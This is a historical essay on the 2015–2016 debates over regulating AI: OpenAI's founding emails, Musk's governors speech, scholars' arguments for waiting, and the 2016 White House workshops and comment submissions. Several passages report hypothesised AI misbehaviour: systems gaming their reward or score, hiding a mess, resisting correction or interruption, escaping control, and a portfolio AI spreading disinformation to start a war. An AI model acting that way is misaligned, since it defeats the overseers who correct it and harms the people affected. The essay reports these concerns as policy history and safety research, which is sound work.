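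Obama's remarks the next year suggest that Musk made little impression on him. In a 2016 interview, *Wired* asked Obama about people "like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom" who feared that AI might outpace human understanding, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Obama thought that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and he based this on talks with his "top science advisers", Inverse reported. He could have understood Musk's argument and still thought the danger remote.

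The trial was a poor place to settle any of this. It was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, and a verdict on that could not show what Musk had said in the White House eleven years earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity because it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She also observed that Musk was creating a company in the same field despite those risks.

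### From a letter to a laboratory

On the evening of 25 May 2015, four days after Musk visited the White House, Altman emailed him about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. Altman had concluded "almost definitely not". If someone was going to build it anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation" (copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

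Altman still supported regulation, at least nominally. He added that the laboratory would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. His premise was also compatible with regulation, since he had never expected the rules he proposed in March to stop AI altogether. But those rules were supposed to help "the good guys" get ahead, and he now proposed that he and Musk take that role themselves. A month later, he suggested that the letter could wait.

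The emails suggest that OpenAI's founding was more than a response to Obama's inaction. Altman had already been working with Musk on the letter since March, and Altman proposed the laboratory. He did not mention the White House in his email, and he may not have known how Musk's meeting with Obama had gone. Isaacson, and Musk in both complaints, described Musk turning to Altman after the disappointing meeting.

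Musk also distrusted Google before he approached government. In his first complaint he said that at the end of 2013 he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind, and spent an hour on a call trying to talk Hassabis out of selling to Google. At the trial he traced OpenAI's founding to Page calling him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about machines (Fortune (2026)). He dated that exchange to 2013 in the complaint but, according to Kastle FM, to 2015 in his testimony, so his dates may be unreliable. In an April 2016 email to an aide, before he had a legal case to support, he explained more simply that AI was powerful and could do harm as well as good, so no single company or person should control it, and "that is why we created OpenAI".

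Some of the founders' safety plans were private versions of what Altman had wanted from a regulator. In the June email he proposed that five people would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when that was not obvious: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October he suggested a "Safety Board", beginning with himself and Musk, which would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. In November he planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and to refer to this rule in the researchers' contracts.

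Such a release rule could have taken effect immediately, whereas a new federal agency would have needed Congress. But the founders would have been checking themselves, since they would have chosen the board members. The rule also would not have bound anyone outside their organization, including Google, the company they were worried about.

Private control also depended on the founders trusting one another, and their trust lasted less than two years. In September 2017, during talks about turning OpenAI into a company, Musk wanted the right to appoint four board members and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, replied that the plan could give him absolute control over AGI, and reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis would create. In the same email, they told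 Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk told them to either do something on their own or carry on as a non-profit.

The other safeguard was meant to be openness. The founders reasoned that if many people had AI of similar power, they could keep any one bad actor in check. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing everything might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever replied that openness was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as long as everyone benefited from the results. Musk replied, "Yup." The public announcement a few weeks earlier had expressed far fewer reservations about openness than the founders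 did in private.

OpenAI was competing for staff from the day it opened, so Musk and Altman, who had been asking the government to restrain a race, now had a strong interest in winning it. On 11 December Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the new staff, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion, because anything like $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and had promised to cover whatever others did not. By his own count, he gave more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020.

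### The speech to the governors

Musk kept asking for regulation. On 15 July 2017 he told the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He argued that car accidents, plane crashes and bad drugs harm some people but do not threaten society as a whole. With AI, he thought, it would be too late to regulate after an accident, as governments usually do. As an example, he imagined a system whose owner wants to increase the value of a portfolio. The system might buy shares in defence companies and then help start a war by spreading false information.

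Musk's request was modest compared with his warning. He wanted a government agency that would first find out what AI developers were doing and write rules only once it understood the situation. This was close to the first part of Altman's 2015 plan. The governors were an odd audience for the proposal, since an agency to watch the whole industry would most naturally be federal, and they had no power to create a federal agency.

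Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised to hear an entrepreneur call for regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the first step was to learn as much as possible. Ducey had been attracting companies to test self-driving cars in Arizona by keeping the rules light. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Ducey suspended the company's tests. This was regulation after the event, as Musk had described it. A state can regulate cars this way because a crash is visible and limited. Musk's case depended on AI being different, and he could not point to an accident that showed it was.

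Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, responded on Twitter with the word "sigh". Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had dismissed the idea of an AI race, told TechCrunch that the people who called AI an existential threat generally did not work in AI. He also asked what behaviour Musk wanted to change, arguing that a regulation has to apply to something people are already doing. He suggested that Musk might start with rules for self-driving Teslas.

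Brooks's question was a good one for anybody who wanted to write safety rules for superintelligence in 2017, but it was less of a problem for Musk's proposal to Ducey. Requiring laboratories to show officials what they were building would have changed behaviour straight away, and nobody would have needed to know how a superintelligent machine would work. Musk had weakened his own case by attaching this modest request to a warning about the end of civilisation, and most of his critics responded to the warning rather than the request.

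Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI took the call for regulation more seriously. In an article for The New York Times that September, he opposed restrictions on AI research, partly because he feared that the United States would fall behind China, but he accepted that AI products needed rules. He proposed three:

- an AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator;
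- it should make clear that it is not human;
- it should not keep or disclose confidential information without the approval of the person it came from.

Governments could have enforced these rules with the technology of 2017. But the rules covered what AI does once people are using it, and would not have addressed Musk's main fear, that a developer might lose control of a very capable system.

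## Was it too early to regulate AI?

Many of the people who opposed Musk's and Altman's calls for regulation thought it was too early for rules, not that AI should never have them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told the BBC in 2015 that it was "much too early to think about regulation", and Andrew McAfee, who co-wrote a bestseller on automation, took the same view that year. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) quoted both men to disagree with them.

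### The Stanford panel

The most authoritative case for waiting came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Eric Horvitz had started in 2014. A panel of 17 published the study's first report in September 2016. The members included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who both thought the warnings about superintelligence were overblown; Astro Teller, who ran Google's X laboratory; and Ryan Calo, the law professor who had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission.

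The AI100 panel considered life in a typical North American city in 2030 and expected AI to advance gradually. Its members agreed that regulating "AI" in general would be misguided, because it had no clear definition and its risks differed greatly between uses. *Guidelines for the Future* added that scare-mongering could turn people against a useful technology, and that bad rules could stifle innovation or push it into other jurisdictions.

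*Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, endorsed this warning in response to growing calls for rules on AI research. But the panel had rejected only a single set of rules for all of AI. It expected various industries to need their own rules for software that uses AI, and it wanted every level of government to have experts who could write them. It also wanted more money for research on AI's social effects, and a clearer right for outsiders to examine companies' systems, since US laws on computer fraud and copyright might forbid reverse engineering.

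The panel's main evidence on regulation was a study of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. Spain and France had strict, detailed rules, and companies there focused on avoiding fines. Germany and the United States had vaguer goals but demanded transparency and enforced the law, and companies there hired privacy staff and took more responsibility. These findings are a reason to prefer the second kind of regulation, but not a reason to delay regulating.

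The panel's policy section covered liability, privacy, jobs and parking fines, but not the loss of control that worried Musk and Altman. Governments could adapt their rules one industry at a time if progress was gradual, but the campaigners argued from the possibility that it would be sudden.

### The arguments for waiting

A law has to specify what it applies to, and nobody could say exactly what AI was. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) reviewed the usual definitions and found none that would work for a regulator. If AI means machines that pursue goals, lawmakers have to define a goal, and on a loose definition even a stamping machine has one. If it means machines that act rationally, the law would cover harmless chess programs and might miss a dangerous program that behaves irrationally.

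However, Congress could have regulated the dangerous part of AI without defining all of it. It could have let an agency write the definition and revise it as the field changed. It could also have regulated something measurable, such as computing power, which an inspector can check without defining intelligence. Scherer, for example, suggested that rules for testing might exclude systems above a threshold of computing power. The difficulty of defining AI was a good objection to a single law covering everything called AI, but a narrow law could have largely avoided the problem.

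A harder objection to answer was that nobody knew which rules would make an advanced system safe. In 2016 researchers were still listing the problems, such as a cleaning robot that learns to cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. A regulator could have ordered developers to prevent such behaviour, but could not have told them how. The best reply is that governments often make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives the people who know the most about a product a reason to make it safe. This works only if the company can afford the damages, so it is of little use against a catastrophe.

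AI researchers also worried about their funding. In 2016, two of their professional bodies warned the White House that false alarm and exaggerated hopes could hurt research, according to extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). AI had suddenly lost official support before, after the Lighthill report, but Lighthill had complained that AI achieved too little, while the alarm in 2016 was that it might become too capable. By then companies were also paying for much of the leading work, and the alarm had so far brought money into the field, including Musk's $10 million.

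Karnofsky gave a better version of this worry in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016). He thought that publicity about the risks led to exaggerated press coverage, which made premature regulation more likely. Researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. There was little sign of this hostility yet. Open Philanthropy had requested 35 conversations with AI researchers, deliberately including likely critics, and held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

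Another argument was that strict rules in one country would move the work to another. Scherer pointed out that AI research needs little physical infrastructure and that people in many places can contribute to the same project. Karnofsky feared that regulation would drive research abroad or underground. But a country can regulate what companies sell there, wherever they build it, as it does with cars. Few AI companies would have given up the American market to avoid a safety test. Scherer also thought that the growing role of large corporations made AI easier to regulate, since they are much easier to find than scattered individuals. None of this helps with a dangerous system that a foreign laboratory builds and never sells, so governments would need an international agreement to deal with that.

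Finally, existing law already covered many uses of AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulated AI in medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration regulated drones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw automated trading. This was the best reason not to create a new regulator for everyday products, but existing law had at least three weaknesses:

- Developers assemble modern software from general-purpose components. The Stanford panel thought it unworkable to hold every maker of components to the standards for the most critical uses, but also unwise to let unregulated components into those uses. It did not resolve the problem.
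- US courts generally award damages only for harm that someone could have foreseen. A system that keeps learning after its sale may do things its designers could not have foreseen, and then the victim might get nothing.
- Regulators lacked experts. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars were accelerating on their own, the Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate the control systems.

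### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments face a similar problem with any new technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

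In 2016, some AI was already at the late stage. Brundage and Bryson noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the most valuable company in the world. It had got there by using AI to deliver search results and advertisements to billions of people. Any government that wanted to change how those systems worked would have had to take on a very large business.

AI that might one day match people at most tasks was at an early stage. Only a few laboratories were openly trying to build it and no customers depended on it, so rules would have been easy to impose. But officials would have had trouble choosing the right ones. Much of the safety research at the time was about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a higher score, as DeepMind's program did on Atari games. Karnofsky worried that a more capable program of this kind might take control of its own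 score and then stop people from correcting it. Today's chatbots learn much of what they know by predicting text, and the transformer, the design behind them, appeared only in 2017. A detailed standard from 2016 would probably have fitted chatbots badly. Altman's idea of keeping advanced systems on computers with no network connection would have been particularly awkward for a product people use over the internet.

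The dilemma is worse if the harm is irreversible, as the campaigners thought it might be with superintelligence. Governments took lead out of petrol decades after it became standard, at considerable cost, but they could still do it. Nobody in 2016 had evidence that could settle whether the campaigners were right. If they were, what governments learned by waiting could come too late to use, but if they were wrong, early rules would delay better medicine and safer cars for no benefit.

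Collingridge advised people deciding in ignorance to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, governments could have hired experts, paid for safety research and asked laboratories to report what their systems could do, since they could easily have dropped any of these measures a year later. A licensing agency is harder to abolish, partly because companies that have passed its tests may defend it because it keeps out new competitors.

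Waiting is also hard to reverse, because the industry grows in the meantime and gains power to resist rules. In July 2016, *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer and Castillo, 2016) recommended patience and "permissionless innovation", the view that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies without asking first. It was too early then to write safety standards for advanced AI, but governments could already have started finding out what the laboratories were building.

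### Experts first

Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, argued that governments already had an AI policy and so could not put it off. They divided it into three kinds. Some policies were directly about AI, such as rules for driverless cars and military research grants. Others affected AI without being about it, such as patent law and tax credits for research. A third kind, which included policies on schools and city planning, had little effect on AI but needed to take it into account. For example, a government that decides what to teach children who will start work in fifteen years is already making assumptions about what machines will be able to do by then.

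Brundage and Bryson thought the most important step was to bring expertise into government. They supported something like Calo's commission, widened to cover AI as well as robots. Because technology companies paid far more than the government, they suggested copying ARPA-E, the Energy Department's research agency, which Congress had allowed to hire top people quickly and at competitive salaries. They also proposed a service to help charities, local governments and small businesses use AI, modelled on the agencies that advise farmers. The service would give experts another reason to take public jobs and let the government influence safety standards by example.

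They wanted research agencies to pay for work on safety and ethics too, and to make it part of the technical projects. The Human Genome Project had funded its ethical research separately, and many people thought that research had changed neither policy nor the science.

Brundage and Bryson only partly answered McAfee and Hassabis. They showed that AI was mature enough to affect billions of people, which was a good reason to regulate how it was already being used. But they did not show that anyone in 2016 could have written useful rules for machines as capable as people. For those machines, they asked the government to study a range of possible futures and prepare for several of them. This was sensible, and it did not require knowing when such machines would arrive.

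### An agency that certifies

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, went further and designed a regulator. In the spring of 2016, he published his plan, which was meant to make AI safer without giving officials the power to ban it.

1. Congress would pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act to make AI safe, secure, open to human control and "aligned with human interests". The act would create an agency of AI specialists, who would define AI and regularly update the definition. Congress would have to approve each version, because the definition would determine how far the agency's power reached.
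2. Developers would test their systems in a closed environment under the agency's rules. The agency might, for example, forbid tests on networked computers or on robots that can handle objects.
3. A developer who wanted a certificate would submit the complete source code, the test results and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would run its own tests and judge the system by published standards, such as the risk of physical harm and the means of human control. It could certify a system for some uses only.
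4. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning that somebody had failed to take reasonable care. If the companies responsible were bankrupt, the victim could claim from a fund run by the agency.
5. If an uncertified system hurt someone, the companies behind it would be strictly liable, which means they would have to pay even if they had been careful. The victim could recover the full amount from any company in the chain, from the developer to the operator.
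6. Courts would decide whether the system was still the version the agency had certified and, if not, who had changed it.

If a hospital used an uncertified program that missed a patient's cancer, the patient could claim all the damages from the hospital, which would then have to try to recover the money from the software company. Hospitals would soon start asking for certificates, which would give developers a reason to apply even though nobody forced them to.

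The plan addresses several of the arguments for waiting. Congress would not have to define AI in advance, and a foreign developer would face the same liability as an American one for products sold in the United States. The agency could also change its standards as researchers learned more.

But the plan was better suited to medical software than to superintelligence. Liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Scherer conceded that if AI really posed a catastrophic risk, it might need something like the approval process for new drugs, which can't be sold until the regulator agrees. Inspecting source code would also tell the agency less about a deep-learning system than about an ordinary program, because most of the system's behaviour comes from what it has learned. The agency would have had to rely on tests, and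 in 2016 nobody had good tests for whether a very capable system shared human goals.

### Division among the advocates

People who feared superintelligence disagreed, mainly over strategy, about whether governments should regulate it. The Future of Life Institute, which had kept regulation out of its open letter, publicised Scherer's article as a case for at least attempting to regulate AI. Three other leading organisations in the field advised against seeking regulation yet.

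Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said that the risks and the policy options were poorly understood and that "advocating for regulation would be premature". It also said that technical safety research might reduce the demand for regulation by showing people that computer scientists were taking the problem seriously.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who had read drafts of Altman's posts the year before, wrote that regulating AI then would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because current systems did a lot of good and posed few risks. He also thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years as much as the industrial revolution had. These views are compatible, but they leave little time for delay if a new agency takes years to set up and learn its job. Karnofsky was open to funding independent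 analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if it concluded that they should stay out for the foreseeable future.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told the White House much the same that summer. MIRI recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and the technology might save many lives. Like Musk and Altman, it feared that developers in a race would cut corners on safety. But it wanted governments to encourage technical research for the time being, and to reward cooperation between developers in the long term.

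Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute had already called government involvement premature in May 2015. In his 2016 submission to the White House, he highlighted four research topics, including how to ensure that people can interrupt a machine that has a reason to resist. In remarks reported by TradeArabia, he said governments could fund research and help with driverless cars and medical privacy, but that it was "still too early really" for them to get involved in a big way. He also warned that humanity might get only one chance to control superintelligence.

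MIRI and Bostrom's institute did the kind of research they wanted governments to support, so their advice suited their interests. It also fit their long-held belief that the hard part was technical and that officials could not require a solution nobody had found. All three organisations needed the goodwill of AI researchers, many of whom disliked the idea of regulation.

The weakness of their position was that neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy named a capability, an accident or a year that would make regulation timely. The National Research Council's 2006 report on nanotechnology had the same weakness.

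## What happened at the White House workshops on AI in 2016?

In the spring and summer of 2016, the White House asked people what it should do about AI. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) co-hosted public workshops in several cities, including a workshop on safety and control, and invited anyone to send in comments. The best-known organisations that feared superintelligence took part and asked for research rather than regulation.

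### Where the idea came from

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as a deputy US chief technology officer, led the work at OSTP. He had considered holding a workshop on AI safety in 2015, according to a participant's published notes.

On 8 October 2015 President Obama had lunch with four of his technology officials and Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab. In Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, Ito recalled a long conversation about AI, the history of the internet, MIT and "many other things". He did not connect the lunch to the workshops or list Felten among the guests. The lunch led Obama to ask for Ito when *Wired* arranged a conversation about AI at the White House in August 2016.

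Obama told *Wired*, in a passage that MIRI reprinted, that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who worried about a superintelligent machine. This remark, made years before the lawsuit, supports Musk's story that he had raised the danger with Obama, but it does not show whether Musk had asked him for regulation. Obama thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would let a later generation see general intelligence coming and work out what to do.

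Felten announced the workshops on 3 May 2016, citing recent breakthroughs in AI and the investment they had attracted. In the announcement, which appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), he described current AI as confined to narrow tasks and nothing like human intelligence. He did not mention superintelligence, but he warned that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways" and that people were increasingly relying on them to operate machinery.

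He also announced an NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which would track AI milestones in government, in companies and abroad, and encourage federal agencies to use AI. Tracking milestones resembled the first part of Altman's 2015 plan, except that the subcommittee could not require companies to share information.

### Four workshops, then five

Felten's announcement covered four workshops, and OSTP's partners for each were mostly universities and scientific bodies.

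| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | University of Washington's law school and Tech Policy Lab |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | AAAI and the Computing Community Consortium |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects in the near term | New York University's Information Law Institute |

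By September, Felten and Lyons (2016) were counting five events, and the White House gave the same number when it published its report in October, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The fifth was probably a session on AI at Stanford on 23 June, during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. It was a late addition, since Spice (2016) still called the Pittsburgh workshop the third of four in a Carnegie Mellon press release from the day before, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*.

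The Seattle speakers included the law professor Ryan Calo and two prominent sceptics about superintelligence, Oren Etzioni and Pedro Domingos (Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016)). The Washington workshop covered cities, the environment, health care and public welfare. One example was a system that the University of Chicago built with the city's health department to predict which children were at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could get to their homes first. The New York organisers limited their workshop to the next five to ten years and to subjects such as inequality, jobs and financial markets. That left the Pittsburgh workshop as the place to urge the government to consider the risk of losing control of AI.

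### Safety and control in Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon held its own technical workshop in Pittsburgh on Monday 27 June, and the public workshop with OSTP followed there on Tuesday. In *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*, the organiser, Scherlis (2016), expected Monday's discussions to inform Tuesday's.

Carnegie Mellon University had a commercial reason for holding its workshop. According to *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), many technical leaders believed that a lack of confidence in AI's safety was now the main limit on its use. The organisers gave the example of a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. It is harder to be confident that the car is safe if it keeps learning after it is sold, or has to deal with other machines that are also learning.

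Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) gives the programme. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei of Google Brain spoke on Monday. John Launchbury of DARPA, Jason Matheny of IARPA and Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council spoke on Tuesday. Mallah was the only speaker from a group that had warned about superintelligence, and he spoke on Monday at the university's event rather than at the White House's.

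Most of what follows about the talks comes from the participant's notes. The participant was worried about losing control of advanced AI and selected points relevant to that problem. They warned that this selection makes superintelligence seem a more frequent topic than it was.

#### Fear of a backlash

Moore, who claimed to speak for the consensus of his university's computer scientists, thought AI could soon save many lives. But he feared that a single accident would frighten the public and lead to a freeze on research, because people would notice one death and overlook hundreds of lives the technology had saved. He thought this was an issue for the next 12 to 24 months, and that researchers shared a duty to prevent it, because one careless team could ruin the field for everyone.

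Grotto argued that Europeans had turned against genetically modified crops in the 1990s because of a few health incidents, and had given up large economic and health benefits. He concluded that officials should never assume the public will see the benefits of a new technology. In the discussion afterwards, someone added that farmers' fear of losing income had also played a part, and that automation might provoke the same reaction among workers.

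This worry gave people who thought superintelligence was a fantasy a practical reason to care about safety. It is a good reason to test self-driving cars thoroughly, since a crash would be a tragedy and a public-relations disaster, but a weaker reason to study a danger that has not hurt anyone yet. It also makes public warnings look harmful, because if fear threatens the field, Musk was harming it whether or not he was right. The comparison with modified crops depends on the public's fears being mistaken, which is what the campaigners and their critics disagreed about.

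Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, about 21 months after Moore spoke, partly tested his prediction. AI research continued and its funding kept growing, though a worse accident might have had a larger effect.

#### How to check a machine that learns

Many of the talks were technical. Moore explained that a learning system can behave in too many ways for anyone to test them all. Engineers can test it in a random sample of situations or try to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. Attempting a proof often uncovers a dangerous case that nobody had thought of. But Sarah Loos of Google pointed out on Tuesday that such proofs can require an enormous amount of computing.

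Horvitz was more concerned about situations that a system's designers had not modelled at all. He suggested using several models together and investigating any problem that appeared in one of them. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, made a similar distinction and admitted that the field had not paid enough attention to safety.

Matheny ran IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Those agencies care a great deal about rare, high-stakes events, for which there is little data, but machine learning usually needs a lot of it. He wanted people to be able to audit an AI system's decisions even when nobody could fully explain them. He also thought measuring progress in machine learning mattered for global security. He invited research proposals from anyone, whatever their qualifications. Of the officials who spoke, he came closest to what the campaigners wanted from government.

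Launchbury argued that progress in AI came from sustained government investment. When someone asked whether countries in an arms race should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky", the audience laughed, and he replied that they should be fast and secure. He then recalled that there had been secure designs for the internet but that a more open and flexible one became widely used instead, an example that hardly supports his answer.

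#### Superintelligence in the room

Horvitz himself raised the subject of superintelligence, to some amusement, and called it the elephant in the room. He said scientists would have to respond to the public's worries and to the experts who shared them. He did not say whether he thought the worries were reasonable, but his position was at least more open than that of the panel he had convened in 2009, which had wanted to reassure the public.

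Mallah put the campaigners' argument in technical terms. He argued that the quantities a machine-learning system adjusts do not match what people care about, so a goal that is slightly wrong in one respect can have a terrible result. A system that explores the world freely may also discover facts about itself, and could then learn to tamper with its own reward or escape control. The audience listened politely. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon took up Mallah's point that learning systems cannot be tested in the ordinary way before release, but nobody asked Mallah about his ideas in the panel discussion that followed.

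Amodei had more success with a similar argument. That month he and several colleagues had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical research problems. He told the workshop that the public was too preoccupied with AGI. He saw losing control of a very capable system as an extreme kind of accident that it was too early to work on directly. The best preparation, he thought, was to fix the same faults in existing systems, such as badly specified goals and programs that get their reward without doing the intended task.

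Companies could agree with this without accepting any claims about superintelligence, and Google endorsed the paper in its comments to the White House a few weeks later. The approach depends on future systems failing in roughly the same ways as current ones. MIRI also recommended the paper, but wanted additional research that would be useful whatever form advanced AI took.

Felten thought neither a robot apocalypse nor mass unemployment was likely, and most other participants agreed with him about superintelligence. Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon wanted people to deal with the problems they already had before discussing Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The note-taker was surprised that so few people took the long-term danger seriously, and suspected that most knew of it only from bad newspaper articles quoting Musk and Stephen Hawking, but later admitted not having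 asked any of them.

When one panel discussed what the government should do, none of the speakers would say that it should regulate the design of AI systems. They preferred that it work with developers and set standards for certification. Scherer had proposed a regulator built around certification that same spring, so the panel was less opposed to rules than it sounded. But Scherer's certificates would have changed who paid for an accident, and there is no sign that the panel wanted that.

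### The request for information

Felten also used the workshop to publicise a request for information, a public call for written comments before the government forms a policy. OSTP published the request on 27 June, asking about eleven topics, including law, safety and control, jobs, research gaps, and prizes to speed up useful applications. Felten and Lyons released the answers on 6 September in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

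There were officially 161 responses but fewer respondents, because X, the Google offshoot that was building self-driving cars, appears twice with nearly the same text, and one person sent three messages in a row. OSTP published long submissions from Google and Facebook alongside a plea from a "Concerned Truck Driver" who expected to lose their job. Another respondent wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Since people chose whether to write in, a count of their views would be a poor measure of public opinion. The responses are more useful as a record of what particular organisations wanted.

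| Organisation | Research | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Federal money for technical safety work | None yet for long-term dangers |
| MIRI | Encouragement for technical safety work | No broad regulation |
| OpenAI | Public money for work on alignment and security | No request |
| AAAI | Money for safety engineering and basic research | New laws, one field at a time |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Support for work on safety and bias | Existing agencies and industry best practice |
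| Niskanen Center | No request for safety funding | None until harm is realistic |

#### The groups that feared superintelligence

Bostrom's institute told OSTP that regulating AI because of long-term dangers would be "extremely premature and undesirable", which was stronger than anything he had said in interviews. Besides research on how to interrupt a machine safely, it wanted the government to pay for work on three other problems:

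- how to supervise a system when people can check only a little of what it does;
- how to stop it from satisfying its goal in a literal but destructive way;
- how it could learn what people want by observing them, given that people are not perfectly rational.

The institute also suggested that the new NSTC subcommittee consult groups that studied the future of AI, including its own. In the previous year, it had informally advised IARPA, the British prime minister's office and the foreign ministries of Finland, Japan and Singapore.

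MIRI explained the danger by comparing it to a problem officials would understand, writing a tax code. Governments struggle to write one that has the effects they intend, because people follow the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. An advanced AI might do the same with its instructions, but at computer speed and without the goodwill or common sense that restrains most taxpayers. Above all, MIRI wanted any policy to ensure that developers released such systems with care rather than "in fear or haste", but it did not suggest how to enforce this.

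The Future of Life Institute suggested that funders devote at least 5 percent of their AI spending to making systems safe, robust and aligned with human values. In 2003, Brad Sherman had failed to get the same share of the nanotechnology budget for social and ethical research. The institute and DeepMind were both willing to ask for binding rules when they had a specific weapon in mind. The institute wanted the United States to support an international agreement on autonomous weapons, and DeepMind called for a treaty banning them.

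OpenAI's submission is the most surprising because it didn't ask for regulation, even though Musk and Altman, who founded the laboratory, had planned a letter asking for it only a year earlier. Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the submission with colleagues and Jack Clark, a Bloomberg reporter. They wanted public money for research on how AI could learn its users' values, so that the field would not have to react to serious problems after they occurred.

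They were more detailed about security. Someone could alter a picture of a stop sign so slightly that no person would notice, yet a computer would take it for a yield sign. An attacker could prepare such a picture on one system and use it against another they had no access to. OpenAI advised the government to check whether its own systems, such as self-driving military vehicles, were vulnerable. It also predicted that AI would leave most people permanently unemployable, and thought the government should plan for this as it does for natural disasters. OpenAI had its own interests at stake too, since it asked for easier immigration for the foreign researchers it was trying to hire.

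#### Scientists and business

AAAI told OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's book on superintelligence and that "false perceptions of threat" should not hold back their work. Yet it asked for more rules than Bostrom did. It wanted lawyers, researchers, manufacturers, insurers and consumer advocates to draft model laws on who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. It argued that legislatures should pass reasonable statutes because individual court cases make bad law.

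AAAI also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. Its example was high-speed trading, where firms had already raced to make decisions faster than anyone could follow. AAAI made this request even though it thought most of its members did not believe in the machines Bostrom feared.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because AAAI was considering systems already in use and could say who might be harmed and what a law should cover, while the safety groups were considering systems that did not exist. But the safety groups' main fear was a race in which developers cut corners, and research funding alone does not stop a race. OSTP could reasonably have concluded from the submissions that no expert on the long-term danger wanted the government to do more than fund research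 and encourage cooperation.

The Chamber of Commerce, which represented more than three million businesses, argued that existing laws and regulators already covered AI well. It dismissed fears of rogue AI because, it said, they assume a machine can become sentient. But MIRI argued in its submission that a machine doesn't need to be conscious to do great harm, because it can do so by pursuing its programmed goal too well. The Chamber also praised companies such as Google for setting up AI ethics boards that went "beyond legal compliance", though by Isaacson's account Google's board met only once.

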